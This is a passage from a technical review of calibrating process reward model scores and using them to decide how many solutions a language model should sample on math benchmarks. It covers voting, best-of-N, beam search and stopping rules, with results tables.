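In practice, Kuang and colleagues got the best results with a simpler weight, the logit of the raw score minus a constant. They chose the constant that gave the most accurate votes on a calibration set. With 32 solutions to each MATH problem and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, voting with this weight gave the right answer on 63.3% of problems, averaged over five solvers. Voting with raw scores reached 60.8%, picking the highest-scoring solution reached 61.8%, and an unweighted majority vote reached 57.1%. Across the five PRMs in their main results, the gain over raw-score voting ranged from 0.2 to 3.2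 points.

A second version estimated every term in the formula, including the solver's accuracy on each problem. It averaged 60.2% over the five PRMs, the same as raw scores. Kuang and colleagues attribute this to poor estimates of the solver's accuracy, which were off by more than 0.2 on average for most PRMs. The gain in voting therefore came from tuning one constant for accuracy. Better probabilities might increase that gain, but only if they are accurate for individual problems.

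A fixed threshold needs even less calibration. To make a system answer only when its success probability is at least 0.8, the developer just has to find the raw score at which the success rate reaches 0.8. But that score varies with the solver and the dataset. *SVR* (2026) trains a model to revise its answer until its confidence passes a threshold. With one threshold for all benchmarks, the rate of wrong early stops was 29.9% over seven benchmarks and 37.0% over the five mathematical ones.

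### From a success probability to a number of samples

If each sampled solution is correct with probability $p$, independently of the others, all $N$ fail with probability $(1-p)^N$. For a chance of at least $C$ that one is correct, we need $(1-p)^N \le 1-C$, and taking logarithms gives

$$N \ge \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

The inequality reverses because $\ln(1-p)$ is negative. Park and colleagues round the result up and never draw more than 64 samples. The table uses their target, $C = 0.99$.

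| True success probability | Samples needed | Chance of a correct solution with 2 samples | With the required number, up to 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 99% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 7 | 75% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 44 | 19% | 99% |
| 0.05 | 90 | 10% | 96% |
| 0.01 | 459 | 2% | 47% |

Overestimating the chance of success lowers accuracy because the system draws too few samples. If the PRM predicts a success probability of 0.9 and the true probability is 0.1, the system draws two samples and has only a 19% chance of getting any correct solution. With the two values reversed, it wastes compute by drawing 44 samples when two would be enough.

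This asymmetry is the reason for using a low quantile. Suppose $p$ is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, and the target is 99%. The mean forecast of 0.5 leads to seven samples, which find a correct solution 52% of the time when $p$ is 0.1 and 76% of the time overall. The 10% quantile is 0.1, which leads to 44 samples, enough to meet the target in both cases. Ma and colleagues average the chance of success over all their predicted quantiles and choose the smallest $N$ for which the average reaches $C$, which is 38 samples here. But if one of eleven quantiles is 0, the average can never exceed 10/11, so any higher target, such as 99%, always leads to the full 64 samples.

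A less cautious setting is sometimes worthwhile. When Park and colleagues used the 90% quantile, accuracy often stayed reasonably high and the compute savings were much larger.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that the system always picks a correct solution if there is one. Independence is a safe assumption for separate samples from one solver on one problem, but it fails if a later attempt builds on feedback from an earlier one. The second assumption is needed because the rule controls the chance that the samples include a correct solution, and the system still has to pick it.

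Drawing more samples can lower accuracy when the selector is weak. ReasonEval-7B, for example, is poor at identifying R1-Qwen-7B's correct solutions on MATH500. A single attempt is right 75.6% of the time, but the solution this PRM scores highest out of 64 is right only 62.8% of the time. With uncorrected scores, the sampling rule drew about five samples per problem and reached 71.9% accuracy. With corrected scores, it drew about eleven and reached 70.2%, so better calibration slightly lowered accuracy.

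### Best-of-N with corrected scores

The table shows the percentage of problems answered correctly when Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B picks the solution. The figures in brackets are the share of the 64-sample budget that the rule used.

| Solver | MATH500: uncorrected | Corrected | All 64 | AIME: uncorrected | Corrected | All 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.8 | 46.2 (64%) | 47.6 | 0.4 | 1.7 (100%) | 0.0 |
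| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.7 | 62.2 (36%) | 64.4 | 2.7 | 3.3 (97%) | 5.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 69.7 | 75.4 (25%) | 76.6 | 9.6 | 15.2 (94%) | 15.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79.9 | 83.7 (23%) | 85.4 | 9.2 | 18.9 (91%) | 11.7 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 67.3 | 80.4 (34%) | 82.4 | 8.4 | 12.2 (97%) | 18.3 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 75.7 | 85.7 (31%) | 86.4 | 14.3 | 18.0 (96%) | 26.7 |

A rule that uses scores to decide how many samples to draw takes only about one per problem when the scores are uncorrected, so accuracy stays at the level of a single attempt. With corrected scores, the rule draws an average of 15 to 41 samples per problem on MATH500 and loses 0.7 to 2.2 points of accuracy compared with drawing all 64. It also draws about four times as many samples for problems at the hardest MATH level as for those at the easiest.

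On AIME the rule saves at most 9% of the samples, yet R1-Qwen-7B scores 8.7 points lower than with the full budget. Having fewer samples can't explain the whole drop. If the highest-scoring of 64 solutions is correct, a random subset of $n$ includes it with probability $n/64$, and it still has the highest score in that subset. Going from 64 samples to $n$ therefore lowers expected accuracy by at most $1 - n/64$, a bound that averages 3.7 points for this solver.

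Chance probably accounts for much of the rest. The gap is about five of the 60 problems. The adaptive figure is an average over 100 trials, but the full-budget figures all correspond to whole numbers of problems, which suggests that each comes from a single run. The standard deviation of one such run could be as high as 5.7 points. For Llama-3.2-1B, both methods drew 64 samples for every problem, yet their results differ by one problem. Qwen-2.5-7B solved about four more problems with fewer samples. The AIME results are too noisy to show that the rule lowers accuracy, but they do show that it saves few samples.

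On MATH500, comparing corrected with uncorrected scores mostly means comparing 15 to 41 samples with one, so any method that drew more samples would have beaten the uncorrected rule. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B gives a fairer test because its uncorrected scores already lead to five or six samples. Correcting them raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 54.2% to 54.5% but took nearly three times as many samples. Accuracy fell by about one point for both Qwen solvers despite the extra samples. The other three solvers gained more, with increases of 0.7 points for R1-Qwen-7B, 2.7 for R1-Llama-8B and 4.3 for Llama-3.2-1B.

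### Beam search

Beam search selects among partial solutions as well as finished ones. In Park and colleagues' version, the solver extends each of eight partial solutions in eight ways, and the search keeps the eight of the 64 results that the PRM scores highest. One adaptive variant changes how many partial solutions it keeps, while the other always keeps eight but changes how many extensions each one gets.

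On MATH500, the second variant used 37% to 99% of the fixed search's samples. Its accuracy stayed within 1.2 points of the fixed search's for the four non-R1 solvers. It did far better for the R1 models. R1-Llama-8B's accuracy rose from 70.2% to 85.4% on MATH500, and R1-Qwen-7B solved 19 of the 60 AIME problems instead of 8, with less than half the samples.

A difference of 11 problems is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but calibration may not be the cause. For R1-Llama-8B on MATH500, the fixed search did much worse than picking the best of 64 complete solutions (82.4%), so heavy pruning seems to lower this solver's accuracy. The adaptive variant prunes less. Once the lowest of the eight forecasts exceeds 0.44, eight samples are enough to meet the 99% target, so each partial solution gets one extension and the search discards nothing. Uncorrected scores would usually exceed 0.44 too,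 but Park and colleagues don't report an adaptive search that uses them. They also ran each search only once and pruned at every fifth step, because a search over 500 problems took about ten hours.

### Does the rule spend samples where they help?

Ma and colleagues varied the target $C$ from 0.5 to 0.999 and plotted accuracy against the average number of samples. With uncorrected scores, the average number of samples hardly changed and accuracy stayed flat. With scores corrected by optimal transport, it varied widely, and accuracy rose as it increased. R1-Qwen-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B came close to their best MATH500 accuracy with about 10% of the full budget, or six samples per problem.

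A rising curve shows that the developer can control the budget, but more samples usually raise accuracy however the system distributes them, so giving every problem six samples might have done just as well. Ma and colleagues don't describe a uniform baseline, and Park and colleagues' tables don't include one. This comparison matters because a constant forecast at the mean success rate is perfectly calibrated, yet it gives every problem the same number of samples. To beat a uniform budget, the forecasts must also differ between easier and harder problems.

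In *Give Up to Get More*, Bae (2026) ran the comparison with stored solutions and the true success probability of every problem. Each method used the same average of 16 samples per problem, and the goal was to find at least one correct solution to as many problems as possible. The last column gives the sampling rule's gain over a uniform budget as a share of the gain from the best possible allocation.

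| Problems and solver | Mean success probability | Best possible gain | Share achieved by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Pythia-1.4B | 0.013 | 8.4 points | 0% |
| CodeContests, Llama-3-70B | 0.074 | 6.0 points | 2% |
| MATH, Gemma-2B | 0.093 | 7.4 points | 13% |
| MATH, Llama-3-8B | 0.268 | 6.3 points | 50% |
| MATH, Llama-3-70B | 0.479 | 7.6 points | 74% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-8B | 0.768 | 1.9 points | 93% |

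Perfect calibration barely helped on the hardest sets, because the rule sends most samples to problems that the solver will probably never solve. After $k$ failures, one more sample adds $p(1-p)^k$ to the expected number of solved problems. After 15 failures, that is 0.001 for a problem with $p = 0.001$, 0.024 for $p = 0.06$ and almost nothing for $p = 0.5$. The next sample therefore helps most on problems of intermediate difficulty.

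Bae points out that how hard a problem set is depends on the sampling budget, and uses success probability times samples per problem as a rough guide. That product is 0.2 to 1.5 in the first three rows. With 64 samples on AIME, it is 0.3 and 1.7 for the two Llama solvers but about 5 to 9 for the other four, where the rule should do better.

If a program can check each answer as it arrives, the system can stop at the first success. Bae found that the gain in this setting depends on how well the available information ranks the problems by difficulty. Using past results from a related model raised the share of problems solved by Pythia-1.4B from 14% to 27%. When Bae added noise to this information, the gain from the recommended method disappeared once the information's rank correlation with the true success probabilities fell to 0.3 to 0.4. Replacing the program with a learned verifier is risky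 on hard problems. If 2% of solutions are correct and the verifier accepts all of these plus 5% of the wrong ones, only 29% of accepted solutions are correct.

### Stopping rules that need no success probability

A system can also use the solutions it has already sampled to decide when to stop. *BEACON* (2025) continues only while the expected improvement in the best reward exceeds the penalty for drawing another sample. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) uses only each reward's rank within the distribution of rewards for that problem, so a strictly increasing correction has no effect. In the ideal case, where the system knows this distribution, stopping at the right moment saves a share $\tfrac12 - \tfrac{1}{2N}$ of the $N$ samples at the same average rank, without any forecast of success. For $N = 64$, the saving is 49%.

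Using agreement among sampled answers is simpler still and needs no reward model. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) reviews a rule that stops sampling when all answers in a recent window are the same. The rule adapts to each solver and dataset without rollouts or a calibration set, but *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) notes that its total compute is hard to predict. That paper instead fixes the total and, after a few early samples, divides the rest according to how well those samples agree.

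No published study seems to compare Park and colleagues' rule with agreement at equal compute. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) provides the closest evidence. With an average budget of three samples per problem, its learned allocation beat a fixed budget on MATH by 5.2 to 6.4 points, while a simple heuristic gained 0.3 to 1.2 points across the tests. So adaptive sampling can help at equal compute, but this result doesn't involve a recalibrated PRM.

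The two approaches should differ most when a solver keeps making the same mistake. Suppose it gives one wrong answer 80% of the time and the right answer 10% of the time. The first four answers are all that wrong answer with probability 0.41, in which case a rule that stops when a window of four answers agrees would stop there. A calibrated forecast of 0.1 would lead to 44 samples, which would almost certainly include a correct solution that a good PRM could pick out. The PRM helps much less on routine problems, where most answers agree because they are right.
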